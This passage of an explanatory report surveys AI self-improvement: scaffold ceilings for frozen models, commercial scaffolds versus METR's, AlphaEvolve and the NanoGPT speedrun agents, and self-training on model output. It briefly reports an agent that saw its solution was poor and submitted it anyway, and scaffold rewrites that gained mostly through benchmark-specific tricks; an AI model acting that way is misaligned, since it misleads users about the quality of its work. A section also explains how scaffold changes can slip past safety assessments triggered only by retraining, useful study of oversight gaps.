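Nearly all the systems described so far improved the software around a model without changing the model's weights. The plugin argument of 2023 holds only if these improvements continue until the system reaches AGI. In September 2026, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argued that such improvements can't continue indefinitely, because a frozen model limits what any scaffold can get out of it.

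### The argument for a ceiling

The argument starts from a score that cannot exceed 1, such as the share of tests that a program passes. If V(z₀) is the score of the first draft and ηₜ is the gain in round t, the gains can't add up to more than the room left:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

A draft that passes 60% of its tests can gain at most 40 percentage points, however many rounds follow. If every round added at least 5 points, the loop could run for at most eight rounds. In a loop that continues indefinitely, the gains must therefore shrink towards zero. The same is true if the maximum score is any fixed value below 100%.

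A self-improvement loop can keep improving only if the limit on what it can achieve keeps rising, and a better scaffold may raise that limit for a while. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its fixes work because one test passes and fails at random. It writes a script that runs the affected code in isolation, and reuses the script in later rounds. The agent can now check fixes it couldn't check before, although its weights are the same.

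The conclusion about frozen models depends on two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of results the agent can reach, without any change to the weights.
- For any given weights W, there is a best quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

If both are true, a frozen model may improve in jumps as its scaffold changes, but it will eventually level off at or below V*(W). Improving further requires new weights or a new architecture. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked their algebra with the proof checker Lean, but this doesn't show whether the assumptions are true of real agents.

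They also proposed, but did not run, an experiment that would hold the model fixed and move it through four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Each version would attempt the same tasks many times. If better scaffolds never solved tasks that the simpler ones couldn't, that would cast doubt on the first assumption. The experiment would be a weaker test of the second, since failing to find a better scaffold doesn't prove that none exists.

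Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. Nobody has measured V*(W) for any model, and a good enough frozen model could have a ceiling above AGI. Shrinking gains can also matter more than their size suggests. An agent whose reliability per step rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% gains 9 percentage points and then 0.9, but by the arithmetic used earlier for BabyAGI, each gain lets it manage tasks about ten times as long. The proof also doesn't cover scores with no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge.

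### Does a frozen model have a ceiling?

The second assumption is harder to accept. A laptop's software can keep improving for years while its processor stays the same. Similarly, a frozen model with a file system can write down what it learns, turn slow reasoning into a program, and call that program when needed. Its files could in principle hold any program, including a much better AI. The practical limit is whether the model could write such a program in a reasonable time.

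Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, give an extreme example. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the scaffold of a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for a simulation of household chores. The scaffold grew from 66 lines to 503 and completed every task used in the search for a better scaffold, without calling the small model. It contained a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object, and recipes such as putting something in the fridge to cool it.

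The score therefore no longer depended on the small model's weights. The assumption covers only scaffolds that the model can build itself, and a much stronger model built this one, so the result doesn't quite refute it. The rules were also fitted to one benchmark. But the result suggests that when one model writes the scaffold for another, the writer's ability can matter more than that of the model using it.

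A frozen model can also train other models. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each in its own scaffold, reached medal standard on 73% of a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The agent can then add a model it has trained to its tools, and that model may have abilities that the frozen model lacks.

If a frozen model could train a full successor to itself, and that successor counted as part of the scaffold, V*(W) would have no obvious limit. If the successor counted as new weights instead, the assumption would still hold but would rule out very little. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that a scaffold with permission to change the model's own weights is not bound by the ceiling, and the same should be true of one that trains a separate, better model.

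The assumption is more believable for a scaffold made of prompts, notes and ordinary programs, on a fixed budget. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that rewrote its own scaffold for several text-based games. Scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four moderately hard games, but not at all on NetHack, which is much harder. The NetHack result looks like a ceiling, but the limit may not have been in the weights, because the game also gave the system little useful feedback and the researchers had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning during play.

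### What happened when agents revised their own work

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how quickly gains shrink. They gave two Claude models 55 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems similar to those used for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and up to four rounds to fix each one. They tested three kinds of feedback between rounds and ran each combination of model, bug and feedback five times, for a total of 1,650 runs. The table shows how many percentage points each later round added to the average share of tests passed.

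| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 15.6 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

These gains shrink as the argument predicts, but some of the decline comes from how the researchers measured it. A solved task counts as a gain of zero in every later round, and the tasks still unsolved are the harder ones. More importantly, the scaffold was the same in every round, so the results can't show whether a scaffold that kept changing would avoid the decline.

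The choice of model mattered far more than the type of feedback. Sonnet solved 85% to 89% of the tasks and Haiku 44% to 49%, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The type of feedback had no detectable effect, though the experiment was too small to reveal a modest one.

The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. The number of lines changed fell by about 23% from each commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. But it also fell by about 14% in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. People usually make the big changes first and then polish, so shrinking edits are weak evidence of a ceiling.

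### Adding more agents

A scaffold can also run many copies of a model at once. If it picks the best of several agents' answers to a task, the result is exactly as good as the best agent's answer. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that adding agents helps a system reach its performance ceiling sooner but does not raise that ceiling.

Across many tasks, though, a team of scaffolds can do better than any one of them if they are good at different things. In one test from *HELIX* (2026), the best scaffold solved 52 of 100 tasks, while 79 were solvable by at least one scaffold. Getting all 79 requires a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, such as a thorough set of tests.

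Without one, the agents can vote. A majority vote gets every task right only if fewer than half of the agents fail on each one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked this by treating their six set-ups, with five attempts each, as 30 agents. There was at least one task that none of the 30 solved, and at least half of them failed on 23 of the 55 tasks (42%).

Voting helped little among the 15 agents that used Sonnet. On average, each failed 14.7% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent and equally likely on every task, a majority would have failed together on about one task in 2,000. Instead, a majority failed on 8 of the 55 tasks, or 14.5%, so the vote was no better than a typical agent. But these agents used the same model with slightly different instructions. Agents built on different companies' models might fail on different tasks, though the researchers did not test this.

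### METR and the commercial scaffolds

The best-known argument over scaffolds concerns METR's measurements of time horizon. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

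In April 2026, the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that the scaffolds METR used in its tests made current AI look weaker than it was. Software engineers had seen coding agents improve dramatically during 2025. The post credited much of this improvement to Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and criticized METR for not testing them.

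In a test published in February, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex, then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed its time horizon.

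The transcripts suggest why the products didn't do better. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, recognised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as they go, while its own tests are fully automatic.

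A commenter pointed out the earlier tests, and a METR researcher confirmed them. The writers corrected the post but still found the result surprising. They had also complained that METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely, and the researcher largely agreed. That shortage makes the scaffold comparison noisy too, so it could miss a moderate difference. METR's result is good evidence that Claude Code and Codex don't greatly extend what a model can do alone, but it is weak evidence of how much they help a programmer working alongside the model.

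Later tests had similar results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool for running commands. It also repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. No scaffold was consistently best. On 45 hard bugs, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

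There were exceptions, which show that a scaffold can suit one model and not another. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

In most broad comparisons, the choice of model matters more than the choice of scaffold. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, found that scaffolds had average effects of less than one point, while the models' averages differed by up to 27 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the range of effects for models was 5.2 times the range for scaffolds.

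### When the scaffold makes a large difference

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that scaffolds often matter more than models on long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard scaffold.

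That comparison favours scaffolds, because leading models by definition have similar scores. A large gap between scaffolds may also mean that one of them is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. But some differences are too large and consistent to dismiss this way.

*StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to improve a scaffold for three kinds of office and IT work. GPT-5.4 proposed changes after studying failures on some of the tasks. For most of the search, the software kept only changes that helped on tasks GPT-5.4 couldn't see. The next table shows scores on ITBench, where an agent must find the cause of a fault in a computer system.

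| Model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.4 gained 31.7 points even on tasks that were not used in the search. The improved scaffold also helped the other three models, although the researchers had developed it with GPT-5.4 alone. This strongly supports the assumption that a scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do. The smallest GPT model did far better with the improved scaffold than the largest one did with the original.

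The changes mostly gave the agent information about its working environment. On another benchmark, the server rejected commands with empty fields, so the new scaffold removed those fields. On a third, it added an instruction to work out dates from the simulated system's clock. Like an experienced employee's advice to a new colleague, this information helps a lot in one workplace but doesn't make the recipient more capable elsewhere. On the benchmark with the strict server, the original scaffold scored 23.3% and the improved one scored 43.7%. Codex scored 41.7% without being adapted to that benchmark.

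Other automatic improvements have been less useful than their scores suggested. Ding and colleagues analysed 21 cases in which rewriting a scaffold significantly raised the score on the tasks used for the search. On average, at least 54% of the gain came from tricks specific to those tasks, and 14% from using more computation. In several cases the new scaffold did worse than the original on tasks not used in the search.

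*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared rewriting the scaffold with trying again using the original one, on the same budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, agents with rewritten scaffolds solved 79% of tasks when tests picked the best of five attempts. Agents with the original scaffold solved 82% with five independent attempts and 87% when they could learn from the previous attempt each time.

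The result was different for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Rewriting the scaffold for each game beat repeated attempts by 80%. Wang and colleagues suggest that long games suit the method because they leave plenty of room for improvement and give feedback along the way. A scaffold seems to help most when the model lacks information it can get by trying things out.

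Much intellectual work doesn't provide that kind of feedback. *MetaRSI / RSI2* counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields. In 53 of them, the check was a program, a simulation or an attempt to reproduce an earlier result. Eight of the fields had no loop. A scaffold that improves itself separately for every workplace and game could be very valuable, but it might not lead to AGI if it can't do the same for work that is hard to check.

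### Letting the model design the improvement process

In most of these systems, people decide how many tasks to run, when to change something, and which version to keep. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) tested whether a model could make those decisions itself. One model wrote instructions for another, either by following a fixed procedure called SkillOpt or by choosing its own steps. People still set the goal, the budget and the final test.

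When GPT-5.5 was the improver, the free approach beat SkillOpt in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. Xue and Yang then repeated two of the comparisons with weaker improvers. The model that followed the instructions was always Qwen3.5-4B.

| Model doing the improving | Mathematics, own process | Mathematics, SkillOpt | Search questions, own process | Search questions, SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
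| None (starting instructions) | 30.6% | 30.6% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | no valid action | 55.6% | no valid action | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The medium-sized model still improved the instructions when left to itself, but less than it did with SkillOpt. The smallest model couldn't operate the free system. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the order is the same on both tasks.

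Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues see this as the pattern to expect from their ceiling, since changing the scaffold improves results only as far as the model allows. The mathematics results also show how far a frozen model can be from its ceiling, because the same small model scored from 31% to 65% depending on its instructions.

More recent results also support giving strong models this freedom. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), Claude agents that ran their own improvement campaigns matched or beat hand-designed procedures in four environments. They also learned from earlier campaigns how to run later ones. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) found that fixed procedures had no consistent advantage over coding agents that directed their own work.

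The model is taking over more of the improver (I in the earlier notation), which people used to write by hand. A stronger model therefore improves both the agent and the process that upgrades it. But if the model is frozen, the part of I that depends on the model's judgement also stays fixed, except for what the model can store as notes and tools.

### Safety checks that wait for retraining

AI companies normally use good scaffolds when they test new models for dangerous abilities. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the weak point is what triggers the next test. Google DeepMind's framework calls for reassessment after a round of post-training (the training that follows a model's main training run). Anthropic's calls for it after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements.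 OpenAI's comes closer to covering scaffolds because it includes agent systems that substantially advance what AI can do.

A scaffold can change between these tests without any training. The improved scaffold in *StarHarness* raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on ITBench by 46 points, and a check triggered only by training would have missed the gain. Finding faults in a computer system is useful, but similar gains could also come in harmful skills.

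Scaffolds can also change how well a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banking conduct. The model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of them correctly when a reviewer checked its work, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy. It ranked first of the four for compliance in the first set-up and last in the second. Changing the scaffold had no significant effect on another of the models, so a company can't assume that a scaffold tested with one model is equally safe with a different one.

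Repeating a full assessment after every change would be impractical. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, and that 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues would instead watch for agents that expand their own scaffolds by writing and keeping new tools. They admit that this would raise false alarms, because many of these tools add little.

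A less demanding precaution is to run a short, fixed set of tests after each substantial change, and to repeat the full assessment if the score rises by more than chance would explain. The tests would need to resemble the agent's actual work, because a scaffold tuned to one company's systems may show no improvement on a general benchmark.

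## AlphaEvolve and the NanoGPT records: agents that speed up model training

A coding agent that can rewrite its own scaffold can also edit the software that trains models. If training becomes faster, a developer can train the next model for less money, or for longer on the same budget, and then use that model to run the agent. In the earlier notation, X is the training software, and the improver I gets better mainly when a new model replaces the old one. Google DeepMind announced the best-known system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025.

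### How AlphaEvolve works

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and makes new ones by editing old ones. But its programs are attempts to solve an engineer's problem, not versions of the agent. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the following loop.

1. An engineer writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
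2. The software picks a parent program from its database, plus a few other earlier programs as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the engineer has supplied.
4. A Gemini model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of existing code and its replacement.
5. The software applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program. It can run the easy tests first, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
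6. It stores promising programs with their scores and returns to step 2.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps programs of different kinds. The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two models, a fast one for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. It needs thousands of proposals per search, while FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions. This lets it use about 100 hours of computing to score a single program.

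The model also suggests changes to the instructions in its own prompts, which the software evolves separately. These instructions are a small part of I that AlphaEvolve edits directly. On a matrix-multiplication problem, the search did worse when Novikov and colleagues switched this feature off, used only a small model, or sent the model the starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier results.

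### What it saved Google

Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices. A small program called a kernel cuts each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each one by the kernel's running time on Google's chips. The rule only divides up the work, so a bad one could slow the kernel down but not make its answers wrong.

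Novikov and colleagues ran the search on half of the matrix shapes and tested the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding it took days. Novikov and colleagues compare this with several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks.

AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processor is half idle. The new rule, a few lines long, leaves less capacity unused for this reason. Google tested it in a simulator and then deployed it across its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

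The chip-design result was less impressive. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the design software Google runs at a later stage found the same improvement independently.

### From a faster component to a faster training run

Suppose a component takes up a fraction f of the training time, and an agent makes it s times as fast. If the old run took 1 unit of time, the new one takes

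(1 − f) + f / s

For a kernel that is 23% faster, s is 1.23. The kernel now needs 1/1.23 of its old time, or about 81%, which saves 19% of the time spent in the kernel. Since the whole run became only 1% shorter, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of it (0.01 / 0.187). With f at 5.3%, even a perfect kernel would not help much:

| Speed of the kernel | Saving in kernel time | Saving in the whole run |
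|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 19% | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 50% | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 90% | 4.8% |
| Infinitely fast | 100% | 5.3% |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. To shorten training by a fifth, an agent would have to speed up nearly every component by about as much as AlphaEvolve sped up this one, or find a training method that needs fewer steps.

The feedback is correspondingly small. Suppose Google uses the saved compute for 1% more training, and the better model then finds 1% more savings than the old one would have, which is probably generous. If the second search is as hard as the first, it saves 1.01% instead of 1%, so k is 1.01. If savings have become 2% harder to find, k falls to 0.99. Savings probably do get harder to find, since an engineer can't retune the same kernel for another 23% every year. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and note that each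 turn of this loop takes months.

### AlphaEvolve in 2026

Google now uses AlphaEvolve much more widely. According to Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system is now a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had taken people months. It also reduced by 20% the amount of data that Google's Spanner database has to write. The update doesn't include a new figure for Gemini's training time.

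The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The difference between this and Google's 1% gain may come more from the starting points than from the tool. Google's specialists had already been tuning Gemini's training for years. The Darwin Gödel Machine also made its largest gains when it started from an unusually weak agent.

In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. The customer provides a baseline algorithm and the goals (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Google DeepMind expects the next breakthroughs to come from "algorithms that can learn, evolve and optimize themselves", but people still have to decide what AlphaEvolve should optimise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints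 and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Google publishes its successes but not the full history of its training software, whereas the full history of the NanoGPT speedrun is public. In this open contest, the winner is the program that most quickly trains a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. The starting model has 124 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model.

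In April 2026, METR classified all 77 records set since May 2024. Together, 36 contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The gains multiply, so METR could divide them up by where each idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times |
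| Invented for the contest | 1.6 times |

Fairly simple changes produced most of the speedup. Those that METR rated shallow or moderate sped up training by about 21 times, and deeper ideas sped it up by a further 1.5 times or so. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library. But a third of the records since January 2025 used newly invented ideas, as ideas that were easy to borrow ran out. By then each change usually saved very little time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that saved roughly half a second to four seconds each.

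Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent combined several operations into a single kernel, and another improved how a kernel reads memory. A third, called Station, adjusted the training schedule and found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep. Recent human records were mostly similar, so four examples are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower. Nobody has published how much computing the agents used, how often they failed, or how closely people directed them.

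More records followed. In June, an AI system from the company Recursive cut the time by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post by Yiping Wang (2026).

In July, METR estimated that each 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, based on suggestions from two of the most active contestants. According to The Decoder, most of that time goes into ideas that fail. METR then started six agents from the 78th record and calculated, for each, the budget at which people would become better value. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,000. At METR's estimated rate, $3,000 of human work buys a gain of about 1.2%.

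GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran the programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements. METR suspects that its scaffold wasted money on unnecessary experiments, though it doubts that a better one would raise the agents' final scores much. The method covers only agents working alone, so it could miss a large benefit to people who use agents as assistants.

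### Agents that experiment overnight

Karpathy made this kind of search easy to copy in March 2026, when he released a simple program called autoresearch. An agent reads a training script, changes it and trains a small model for five minutes. If the model predicts unseen text better than before, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it reverts the change and tries another.

VentureBeat reports that one overnight run completed 126 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, a drop of a little under 3%. In a two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes one that addressed a set of weights with no regularisation, a standard technique that stops weights from growing too large. The people who had tuned the code for months had not noticed it was missing.

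The gains held when Karpathy applied all 20 changes to a larger model. The training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is good evidence that the agent had not just fitted its changes to one small model. However, the larger model was still fairly small, as Fortune (2026) points out, and the test doesn't show that the changes would help a model thousands of times the size.

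The result of a single night's search can also vary a lot between repeats. In *AlphaLab* (2026), researchers let agents tune a small language model in 20-minute training runs and repeated one search five times with GPT-5.2. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.025 bits per byte, almost as large as Karpathy's overnight gain. The data and models were different, so this doesn't cast doubt on his result, but one night's score is a poor way to compare two agents.

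Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran far larger searches on a separate track of the NanoGPT contest. This track counts training steps instead of time, and contestants may change little except the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights at each step) and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7. After about 10,000 training runs, Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

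The agents did this mainly by combining and tuning methods that people had published, some of them during those two weeks. Claude Code found one of the most useful methods only because the researchers restarted it, which led it to check the latest public submissions again. When Prime Intellect allowed only new ideas, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The researchers stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart a stalled agent.

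In a later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect removed internet access and tested 18 models. The models started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, although the human record was by then 2,600.

| Model | Best after 24 hours | Best overall | Length of best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
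| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

The 24-hour column is the fairer comparison, because Prime Intellect usually extended only the runs that looked promising. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still lead in that column. Most of the models had similar ideas, but the best models ran better experiments. They reran tests with borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version, and removed changes that had stopped helping. Weaker models sometimes took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad.

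None of the 18 models found a fundamentally new method, but the experiment is some of the best evidence that better models are better at improving training. It doesn't test whether the improvements they find would produce a noticeably better model. Prime Intellect isn't sure that tricks from the contest would work in real training, but some have. The Muon optimiser, which a person invented for the third record on the main track, later helped train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

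### Whether discovery has sped up

If agents were already driving rapid progress in algorithms, public records should be falling faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, compares discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms with those of earlier years. Security shows by far the clearest change:

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to the date shown |
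|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

AI is explicitly credited with much of the rise in flaws found in cURL and OpenSSL, but with only a small share of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft. The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly, so many of the newly found flaws may matter less.

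METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but it was hard to measure by how much. The number of new combinatorics papers posted to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR considers this only weak evidence of acceleration. Solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős also seem to be coming faster, but METR had no reliable record of the earlier pace.

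METR examined seven long-running series of algorithmic improvements, including the NanoGPT records, a similar contest for image classifiers, and the chess program Stockfish, and found no clear acceleration up to August. An AI system cut the image-classifier record by 23%, but people had made improvements that large before. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

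The lack of acceleration in these contests is puzzling, because their automatic scoring suits agents well. METR's possible explanations are that people have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, that language models may be better suited to that work, or that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. The companies also run internal tests of training speed, which don't appear in public records.

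METR's July study offers another explanation, which it calls apple-picking. An agent can find only some of the possible improvements. It finds those quickly and cheaply, after which more spending brings little, while people can keep finding improvements of other kinds. This fits the NanoGPT results, where agents were good value only on small budgets. It might also explain the contrast with security. Hundreds of people have already searched a short training script for ways to speed it up, whereas there is a vast amount of software that nobody has checked carefully. On this account, each new model brings a burst of gains because it can find improvements that earlier models couldn't, and the gains then tail off until the next model.

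### Why these loops need a fast, exact score

Fast testing matters because most ideas fail. About 3% of the changes in Karpathy's two-day run helped. A team that had to train a large model for two months to test each change could run six tests a year. At a 3% success rate, it would wait about six years for one improvement. Teams choose two-month tests more carefully than an agent chooses five-minute ones, but they are unlikely to choose well enough to make up the difference.

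The score also has to be precise, because a long search turns up many lucky results. If an agent tries 700 useless changes and each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking good, it will keep about 35 of them. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it will probably keep one or none. Prime Intellect therefore required each claimed record to pass on its average over eight training runs, by a margin that luck alone would produce only about 1 time in 1,000.

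Some AI research has scores of this kind. An engineer can measure within minutes whether a kernel is faster or a model answers requests more cheaply. METR expects some post-training work to be cheap to check as well. New methods for the main training run are much harder to check, since it may take millions of dollars of compute to learn whether one helps a leading model. Researchers therefore try ideas on small models first, where an agent can run hundreds of tests, but the results may not hold for large ones.

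Other research has no single score. Novikov and colleagues exclude work that needs experiments by hand, which includes much of natural science. METR points out that other scientists usually judge physicists, chemists and biologists on the quality of their work, not on a number. Even the speedrun's score captured only part of what mattered. It measured the seconds Muon saved on a tiny model, but the optimiser's importance became clear only when other developers tried it on large ones.

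## Models that retrain themselves on their own output

AlphaEvolve and the speedrun agents change the software that trains a model. A model can also write the text it trains on, which is the other main input to training. If training on that text improves the model, the improved model may write better text for the next round.

Training changes what a model can do, while a scaffold can only use the abilities a frozen model already has. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more lasting, with benefits that carry over to many tasks, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to undo. An agent can delete a bad note from its memory, but a developer who has trained a bad habit into a model usually has to go back to an earlier copy of the weights.

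### Where new information could come from

One objection from 2023 was that nobody could teach GPT with text written by GPT. A program that plays Go can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who won. A language model has no such rules for judging which of its sentences are right, so it would learn its own mistakes along with everything else. Another sceptic thought that if OpenAI had GPT-4 write 40 trillion tokens to train GPT-5, this would only replicate noise.

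One reply was that the model could check its own output for mistakes. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-4, which found invented facts in its answers and rewrote the answers without them. This can work because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. But *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) points out that such methods are limited by the model's own judgement. A model that has learned something false will tend to approve answers that repeat it.

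Some kinds of work have a checker that doesn't depend on the model. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm in under a minute that 89 × 97 equals 8,633. A computer can run a program on test cases, and a proof checker can go through a formal proof line by line. The result of the check is information the model didn't have. If exactly one of eight equally plausible attempts is right, learning which one provides three bits (log₂ 8).

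### Sampling, filtering and retraining

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 times for a program that finds the median of a list. A correct program sorts the list and takes the middle number, or averages the middle two if the list's length is even. Ten of the model's programs do this. Another 20 sort the list but always take a single middle number, so they work only on lists of odd length. The other 70 don't sort the list.

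The developer runs all 100 programs on some test lists, discards the ones that fail, and trains the model on the rest. For simplicity, assume that the retrained model writes each kind of program as often as it appeared in the training set.

| Test lists | Programs kept | Share correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| Odd lengths only | 30 | 33% |
| Odd and even lengths | 10 | 100% |

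The model gains nothing without tests, as the sceptics expected. With the weak tests, it improves once and then stops, because every program it now writes passes. A second round keeps them all, so accuracy stays at 33%. Further progress requires a better test or a new problem.

The method also needs at least one success to learn from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If its success rate is one in a million, the same number of attempts gives it a 0.01% chance. Training on easier problems may enable the model to solve harder ones, which it could then learn from in the next round.

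### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

Zweiger and colleagues at MIT built SEAL, a system that trains a model to write useful training material for itself. In their main experiment, the model has to learn facts from short passages and then answer questions without access to the passages.

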